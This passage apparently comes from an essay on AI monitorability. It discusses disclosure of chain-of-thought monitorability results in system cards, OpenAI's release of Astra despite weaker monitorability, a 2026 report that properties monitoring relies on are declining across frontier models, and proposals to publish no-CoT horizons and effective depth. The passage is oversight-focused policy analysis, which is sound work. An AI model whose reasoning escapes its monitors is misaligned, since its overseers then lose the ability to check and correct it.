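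The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues instead asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when training and deploying models. OpenAI did much of this with Astra, publishing unfavourable results in detail and explaining why it released the model anyway. Korbak and colleagues could still reasonably disagree about whether a substantial decline in monitorability should have delayed the release. Disclosure is becoming more than a request in the EU, where, as Constantin explains, the code of practice for general-purpose AI turns it into a report to the AI Office.

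The trend extends beyond Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of frontier models since May, some of the properties that monitoring depends on have weakened faster than AISI expected. A decline across frontier models fits Pachocki's view that monitoring will get harder whatever developers do about architecture. But it doesn't rule out additional harm from loops, which a general rise in capability could hide.

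More disclosure could help separate the two. draganover wants every frontier developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' no-CoT horizons change with base-model perplexity. If developers also published each model's effective depth, outsiders could check whether deeper models have longer no-CoT horizons than their perplexity would predict.
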